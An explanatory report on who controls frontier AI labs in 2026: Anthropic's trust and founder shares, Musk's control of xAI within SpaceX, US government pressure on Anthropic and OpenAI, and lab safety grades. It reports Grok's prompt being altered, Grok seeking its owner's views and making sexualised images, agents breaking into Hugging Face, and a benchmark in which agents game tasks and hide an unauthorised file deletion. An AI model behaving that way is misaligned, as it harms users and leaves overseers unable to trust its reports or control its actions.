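Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing and may also become a lender. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent on its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The rate is 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. The notes allow Anthropic to keep expanding when cash is short, but they also make it more expensive to slow down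 later, because the debt grows whether or not a new model is on sale.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic describes its directors' balancing duty on the first page of the prospectus, so shareholders who lose money because the company holds back a dangerous model cannot claim they were not warned.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus nevertheless plays down both the danger of AI and how much Anthropic would sacrifice to reduce it. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its research for safety unless the rest of the industry does the same. This fits Gan's model of the race, in which a lab that slows down alone gets only part of the benefit. It also means investors need not expect Anthropic to slow down alone, which would be the most expensive kind of caution.

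According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that its business will lose to rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Many researchers consider recursive self-improvement the point at which human control is most likely to fail. If the trustees wanted to pause that work, shareholders could quote the prospectus to argue that a pause would ruin the company.

### Founders or the stock market

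Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain why a company might want this much protection. He says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors had a duty to shareholders to accept it, even if they considered him the wrong owner for a public forum. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer because of its effect on the public, and the founders could vote it down. A promise alone is not enough. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, for example, but the motto was not legally binding.

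Founder control has not generally hurt investors in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980 newly listed technology companies with several classes of shares had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class had trailed by 2.4 points. But the difference may arise because successful founders are better able to demand extra votes, and high returns do not show whether a company's products are safe.

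An obvious objection to Class F is that it protects the founders' judgment whether it is good or bad. Two of the seven are siblings, and they need only two of the others for a majority. If the group became convinced that only Anthropic could be trusted to build AGI first, public shareholders could not restrain the group, and the trust could replace only three directors without the group's consent. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worries about a Silicon Valley "bubble" in which people really believe that their work is good for humanity. She told Ortutay that somebody immersed in it might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

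Anthropic could also have insulated itself from investors by giving the trust the founders' 50.1%, or by letting the trustees choose the seventh director without the committee's consent. Either change would have kept impatient shareholders out just as effectively and made the founders easier to remove. That might have been a mistake if the trustees turned out to be badly informed, as OpenAI's directors were in 2023. But Anthropic, which fears concentrated power, has given most of the power over itself to the people who run it. In 2026, before the founders had a Class F share, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on military use, so they could turn down at least some lucrative business without the share.

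### Has the trust changed a decision?

The trust has clearly affected who sits on the board, and two directors it chose, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither is an AI researcher, although Narasimhan runs a drug company, which routinely decides whether products are safe enough to sell.

There is much less evidence that the trustees have changed what Anthropic does. The company gave up revenue by restricting access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The trustees advise on such decisions, but management had its own reasons to be careful, including the damage to Anthropic's reputation if criminals misused the model. The restriction would be evidence of the trust's influence only if management had first planned a wider release. Changes in the company's safety policy are hard to attribute for the same reason, since the outcome alone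 does not show what the trustees advised.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year, closes with a commentary from the trust. The trustees could use that commentary to list the decisions on which they had disagreed with management, and what happened next. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", and such a list would let readers judge the trust by the same standard. The public already has some of this information about OpenAI's safety committee, because its chair had to testify in court about the delays it had requested.

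## xAI inside SpaceX, a lab under one founder

Elon Musk alone controls xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, whereas Anthropic's seven founders share control of their company with a trust. Musk started xAI in March 2023, five years after he failed to get control of OpenAI, and his rocket company, SpaceX, has owned it since February 2026. Before SpaceX's shares went on sale in June, the company warned investors that Musk would control the outcome of anything that needed shareholders' approval.

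### From benefit corporation to part of a rocket company

xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with the stated purpose of having a positive impact on society and the environment. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required an outsider to assess its progress every year and the company to publish a report.

xAI never published one. It quietly gave up the status in 2024, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion, and the change became known only when a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the corporate filings. In May 2025 Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation, in the lawsuit that accused OpenAI of betraying its public purpose. Benefit-corporation law does little to restrain directors, so xAI probably lost few real constraints, but it did escape a duty to report on its effects on the public.

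In March 2025 xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, and in February 2026 SpaceX acquired them both. Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. The second deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and paid 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Isidore's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies* reports that investors had recently valued the two companies at $800 billion and $230 billion. xAI's owners therefore got 20% of the combined company, compared with the 22% they would have got at the earlier valuations. By that measure SpaceX's other shareholders did not overpay, but they took on a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, and much of the revenue came from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides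 Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

The merger solved xAI's money problem without giving any new investor a say. SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion in its listing, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and had put AI computing first among its plans for the money. (Anthropic's offering in November was a record only if one leaves out the extra shares that SpaceX's underwriters bought.)

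### Votes from shares Musk has not earned

SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Musk owns nearly all the Class B shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the vote at 82.3% if the underwriters took up their full option, which they did. Based on the share counts in the same filing, he has about 46% of the equity.

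| Holder | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, vested shares | 36% | 62% |
| Musk, unvested shares | 10% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 54% | 18% |

Musk can already vote the unvested shares, which are an incentive award. A billion of them vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million depend on market values and on enormous data centres in space.

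Musk's unvested shares, which he has not yet earned, could keep him in charge even if he sold all his others. A Class B share normally converts to Class A when its owner sells it, and Class B holders elect just over half the directors. If Musk sold all his vested shares, he would fall to about 45% of the general vote, but his unvested shares would make up about 73% of the remaining Class B. He could still choose five of the eight directors with a tenth of the equity.

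Musk's control could also continue after his death, a possibility he once raised about OpenAI, according to Altman. SpaceX's charter lets Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they pass to family members or certain trusts.

In early 2024, Musk sought less control of Tesla, his car company, than he plans to keep at SpaceX. He asked for about 25% of Tesla's votes, which he called enough to be influential "but not so much that I can’t be overturned", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026).

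### Who could overrule him

Only the holders of a majority of Class B can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) reports that public fund overseers who objected to the plan pointed out that he can be fired only if he votes against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie of Reuters that the provision was "not common". Controlling shareholders usually let the board dismiss the chief executive and rely on their power to replace the board afterwards. That arrangement allows a public fight like the one at OpenAI in November 2023. At SpaceX, Musk would keep his job even if the other seven directors voted unanimously to dismiss him.

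SpaceX classed five of its eight directors as independent under the stock exchange's rules. One of them, Donald Harrison, is a senior executive at Google, which competes with xAI. Antonio Gracias, whom SpaceX did not class as independent, runs an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth $20.2 billion in total. He also sits on the committee that recommends new directors.

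That structure gives no one but Musk a reliable way to stop a model's release. The board could order a halt, but he can replace most of its members. SpaceX planned two board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, and did not list AI model safety among the duties of either. It said management was directly responsible for assessing risks. A SpaceX director who wanted the kind of delay OpenAI's safety committee has requested would have to persuade Musk.

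Shareholders have even less chance. In *Forget 'TechnoKing'* (2026), Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that Musk is removing shareholders' three strongest means of controlling an executive. The first is voting. To propose a resolution, shareholders need 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds only 18% of the votes combined, so shareholders can't meet that requirement without soliciting him.

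Shareholders also need 3% of SpaceX's stock to sue on the company's behalf. At Anthropic, a shareholder with $2 million of stock can sue over the directors' balancing duty. SpaceX shareholders also give up class actions and jury trials in disputes with the company. The 3% rules rely on a law that Texas passed only in 2025, and SpaceX expects court challenges.

Lenders, suppliers and staff have more leverage, because Musk needs things from them that his voting control cannot give him. SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026. It buys its AI chips order by order, with no long-term contracts, and it told investors that a tight labour market had made hiring harder, particularly for AI.

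### Changing Grok's politics

Grok answers people publicly on X, so outsiders have been able to see what happens when its owner dislikes an answer. Like other chatbots, it receives standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. Changing a line of the prompt takes minutes and requires no retraining.

In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking, and the company removed it. On 14 May Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in reply to unrelated questions. The next day xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.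 It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok around the clock.

xAI authorized the next changes to Grok. In June Musk complained that Grok was parroting the "legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Within days xAI had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Outsiders could see the instruction because the company was now publishing Grok's prompts. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

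xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised on 12 July for "horrific behavior". It blamed a software update, separate from the underlying model, that had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by X's users. It also identified a few instructions that had contributed, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission. The American government was less troubled: on 14 July the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

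The clearest case of direct control came in the same week, when Musk objected to a Grok response that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. He called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's main worries. The New York Times, which reported the exchange, tested successive versions of Grok on a set of political questions. It found that the changes had moved many answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, though some on social issues had moved left.

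### When Grok looked up its owner's opinion

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025. Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a contentious question. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for what Musk had written about the subject, then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction in the prompt that told it to do this.

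xAI confirmed the behaviour on 15 July. It explained that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers should come from Grok's independent analysis.

Grok's loyalty to Musk seems to have been unplanned, unlike the hidden loyalties that worry Davidson and colleagues, and that makes it more worrying in one respect. Grok favoured its owner because it had information about who owned it, and publishing the prompt did not reveal the problem. Users could catch it because Grok displayed its searches. If Grok had absorbed Musk's views in training, it would not have needed to search for them, and users could not have caught the problem this way.

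### The sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, most of them women and some of them children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make such pictures.

Governments then acted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. On 14 January California's attorney general announced another investigation, and X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Two days later California ordered xAI to stop producing such images, and on 26 January the European Commission opened its own proceedings. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access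 within weeks, after they were promised better safeguards.

The company sold permissiveness as a feature, so the flaw was not simply an oversight. SpaceX disclosed that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have looser guardrails, increased its legal and regulatory risk, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*. It had reserved about $530 million for probable litigation losses, partly over sexualised images. In August the company reported setting aside more than $350 million, according to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026), though the two figures may not cover the same cases.

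### The case for one person in charge

One-person control has advantages. Decisions are fast, everyone knows who is responsible, and nobody has to wonder whether a board, a trust or a cloud supplier is in charge, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Like Larkfield's founder, Musk can ignore investors who want a risky product released, but he owns 46% of the equity, so he bears far more of any loss than she would.

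Grok's record supports the claim about speed, but Musk mostly used that speed for his own priorities. He could have Grok's answer about Western civilisation changed overnight. When Grok was undressing strangers in images, the company first charged for the feature and took more than two weeks to stop it.

Responsibility was much less clear than one would expect from the argument. xAI blamed an employee in February 2025, an unnamed person in May and a software update in July, while Musk blamed manipulative users. Some or all of these explanations may be true. If two people could rewrite Grok's politics without permission, Musk had less control over his lab than one would expect from his votes. If they did have permission, xAI misled the public. xAI investigated itself, whereas an independent committee could have investigated and published its findings.

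The financial argument is weak for a company as large as SpaceX. A loss of $530 million would cost Musk about $244 million through his shares, but that is only 0.03% of the company's value of almost $1.8 trillion. The most serious harm was to the people in the pictures, who had no particular stake in SpaceX.

Founder control can't explain every failure, since other kinds of lab also produce embarrassing outputs, as Google did with its image generator. It better explains why Grok's answers followed Musk's complaints and why effective resistance came from governments. The merger gives those governments more assets to target. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over violations by X, even though the two companies were then linked only through Musk. SpaceX now owns both. But governments also rely on SpaceX for launches and communications,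 which may make them hesitate to penalize it over Grok. American federal agencies supplied about a fifth of its revenue in 2025.

### Mark Zuckerberg at Meta

Meta's founder has similar power with a much smaller stake. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the company and controls about 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public*. That is almost exactly the voting power a 13% stake gives him at ten votes a share. Other early holders also had super-voting shares when Facebook listed in 2012, and voting power became more concentrated as they sold, Wang and Binnie report. The same could happen at SpaceX if other holders of Class B shares sell. Meta's board, unlike SpaceX's, has the usual power to dismiss its chief executive, though Zuckerberg could then replace the directors. He has used his position to spend tens of billions of dollars on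 virtual reality over investors' objections, and then even more on AI. He bears a smaller part of the financial loss from a mistake than Musk does, and Meta's other shareholders are no more able to outvote him than SpaceX's are to outvote Musk.

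## US government power over the labs in 2026

Unlike the public shareholders of SpaceX and Meta, a government can cut off a lab's customers or order it to withdraw a product. The United States did both to Anthropic in 2026. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to drop two limits on military use. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days.

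### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

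In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts.

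The two men met on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

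Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

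### The supply-chain cases

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Congress passed the first law in 2010 to protect military systems from an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition that covers manipulation by any person.

The government based its case on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. Once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to the deployed model, the government argued that the company might secretly sabotage a future version.

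Lin did not believe the government really feared this. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April, according to news reports she cited, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond the 2010 law, which allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems but does not allow a boycott by every defence contractor. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

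Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. Two of its three judges held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also found no constitutional violation. Their concerns at the May hearing may explain the ruling. Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those concerns are reasonable, but they apply to every lab's models, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI of this kind.

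Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

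For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott and the ban across other agencies.

The designation alarmed customers before any court had ruled on it. More than 100 businesses asked Anthropic about it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Judge Lin suspended the measures after 27 days. A smaller lab, or one that waited longer for a ruling, might have had to sign. Anthropic's stock market listing went ahead in November, and its prospectus lists political backlash as a risk.

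### Early access to new models

Mythos also changed the government's overall approach to AI. After Anthropic announced the model's hacking abilities in April, the White House drafted an order on the most advanced models. One version would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Trump withdrew that version on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competition with China.

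The order he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, reduced this to 30 days. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order rests on the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law. It describes the arrangement as voluntary and states that it creates no licensing requirement.

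Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July.

The government apparently acted because Amazon reported that someone could get around the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If so, Amazon helped take Anthropic's best products off the market even though its Anthropic stock carries no votes. Transformer calls the decision arbitrary because the government made it without formal testing or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

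The legal basis was also doubtful. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, a person using a chatbot has at most potential access to what the model might write later, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but the category that would have covered them came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

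The government next intervened at OpenAI. On 26 June the company announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release. The government had delayed that release for 12 days without issuing an order or citing any law.

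### Is this a licensing system?

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a product until an official approves it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, argues that the United States now has such a system in practice for frontier AI. He makes the case more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his view, none of the government's steps amounts to licensing on its own, but together they let it decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The export controls on Anthropic showed other developers what might happen to them if they refused.

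There is good evidence of this for June and July 2026, when officials withdrew one company's models and held back another's. It's harder to say whether labs have needed permission since then, because the rules are secret. The administration reportedly finished the framework required by the June order in early August and declined to publish it. Conner lists some of what the public doesn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a lab that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. Several senators have written to ask for details. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce its request for the framework. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about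 the framework.

An ordinary licensing system would have given the labs more protection. A drug company knows what evidence its regulator wants and can appeal a rejection, but a lab preparing a new model in 2026 had no published standard to meet and no established way to appeal.

### Elected officials or unelected founders

Hegseth defended his decision on democratic grounds, writing that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He had a point about the executives, since Americans can vote a president out but have no vote on who runs Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or SpaceX. Governments also did more than any shareholder or director to stop Grok from editing photographs to undress people.

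In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a narrower argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Michael said that in one negotiation Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call for permission when it needed an exception to a ban. A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on a system with that condition.

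This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to make easier, but it doesn't justify making a truck manufacturer with a Pentagon contract stop using Claude for its payroll. An early legal analysis on Lawfare similarly found that Claude raised concerns about the supplier's reliability but that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

The opposing view is that power over AI can also concentrate in the government. None of the government's actions in 2026 amounted to nationalisation, since Anthropic kept its owners and managers. But a lab's freedom to refuse is one of the few obstacles facing a head of state who wants to use AI to seize power. Hegseth tried to make it ruinously expensive for Anthropic to refuse the use of Claude for surveillance of Americans and in weapons that fire without a human decision. There is no public evidence that he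 or Trump intended to use Claude unlawfully, but a later president with worse intentions would benefit if every lab had learned not to refuse. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own classified contract within a day of the government's measures against Anthropic, though some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Secret control over releases carries a similar risk. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a product that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. Neither is known to have happened, and he accepts that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also warns that even well-intentioned government control over releases will become a political tool for later administrations. It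 would prefer labs to share new models with the Commerce Department's existing testing centre a few weeks before release.

The democratic argument for government power over the labs is strongest when officials apply published rules to every lab and a court can review their decisions. In 2026 the government singled out one company for public punishment and negotiated privately with another.

### What the law can stop

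| Action in 2026 | Legal basis | Position at the start of December |
|---|---|---|
| Order to all agencies to stop using Claude | Presidential directive citing no statute | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Boycott by all defence contractors | None that permits it, Lin held | Struck down |
| Exclusion from sensitive military systems | The 2010 procurement law | Struck down |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | The 2018 procurement law | Upheld 2–1; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
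| Early access to new models | The president's general authority | In force, voluntary, details secret |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export regulations | Ended on 1 July |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A request | Ended in July |

The First Amendment was Anthropic's most useful protection in Lin's court. Lin relied partly on *NRA v. Vullo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which officials cannot avoid free-speech law by attacking a critic's business relationships. Hegseth and Trump made her task easier by posting their motives online. She could also examine the memo and the dates when officials wrote it, because a formal designation requires a written record.

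The courts are much less help to the labs against an informal request. Judges would quickly block a compulsory licensing system that had no basis in an existing law or a new one from Congress, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. But OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6, so no judge had to decide whether the government could have forced it to. Export controls are also difficult to challenge, because Congress has exempted most decisions under them from the Administrative Procedure Act, one of the laws Lin used against the designation. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's ban, it weighed possible military harm against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

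Congress could set clearer limits. Conner wants a law that lets the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model. It would require disclosure, provide access to the courts and perhaps allow Congress to override the restriction. He sees two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

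The bill would at least make the rules public and apply them to every American lab. In Gan's model of the race, a common rule works much better than one company slowing down alone. But the new department would have far more power over the labs than the Commerce Department used in June, and its head would presumably answer to the president. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. If the ban covered every American lab, Anthropic would have less reason to fear that it would lose the race by giving up this work, though Chinese companies could still overtake it.

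## Safety grades, changed promises and staff warnings across the labs

No law binds every lab, so safety still depends mostly on the people who run each one. If ownership makes a large difference to how they behave, labs with different kinds of owner should get different results when outsiders judge them by the same standard. In the broadest comparison of 2026, the two founder-controlled labs came last among the American companies. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their promises to pause dangerous work, despite having four different kinds of owner.

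### The AI Safety Index

That comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. Five companies answered the survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

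Seven outside experts graded the evidence, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, then averaged them within each area and averaged the six results.

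| Lab | Who controlled it in mid-2026 | Overall grade | Change since winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust and private shareholders | C+ (2.66) | None | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit | C (2.28) | Down from C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | A listed parent company | C (2.01) | None | C | D |
| Meta | One founder | D+ (1.32) | Up from D | C- | F |
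| xAI | One founder | F (0.65) | Down from D | D | F |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ in "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

The two founder-controlled labs, Meta and xAI, have the lowest grades, but five labs are too few to establish a link between ownership and grades. If the order were random, these two would take the last two places one time in ten. Google is a borderline case because Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold Alphabet shares with extra votes. If Google is counted as founder-controlled, the three founder-controlled labs take the last three places, which would also happen by chance one time in ten.

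Part of the pattern also comes from the method, because company structure is one of the indicators. The experts could therefore give Anthropic credit for the feature whose effect is in question. Averaging the published letter grades without the governance area gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.5. The order stays the same, but Anthropic's lead is smaller.

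The effect of a company's structure is harder to separate from the effect of the people who chose it. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they set up a trust, and they might have run an ordinary company carefully too. A lab controlled by one person can evidently move in either direction, since Meta rose from sixth place to fourth under Mark Zuckerberg and xAI fell from fourth to seventh under Elon Musk. The reviewers noticed that Meta was taking the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a leadership reshuffle.

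The index has other weaknesses. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It also relies on what they disclose, so a secretive lab with good safeguards would score badly. Some indicators reward cooperation or agreement with particular positions, such as answering the institute's survey or endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The evidence also stops before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

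The reviewers criticised Anthropic, despite its high rank, for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

### How often AI agents cheat

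Most of the index concerns what companies write, promise and disclose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, measures how their models behave. One of its 17 benchmarks tests for reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the job.

The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

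| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

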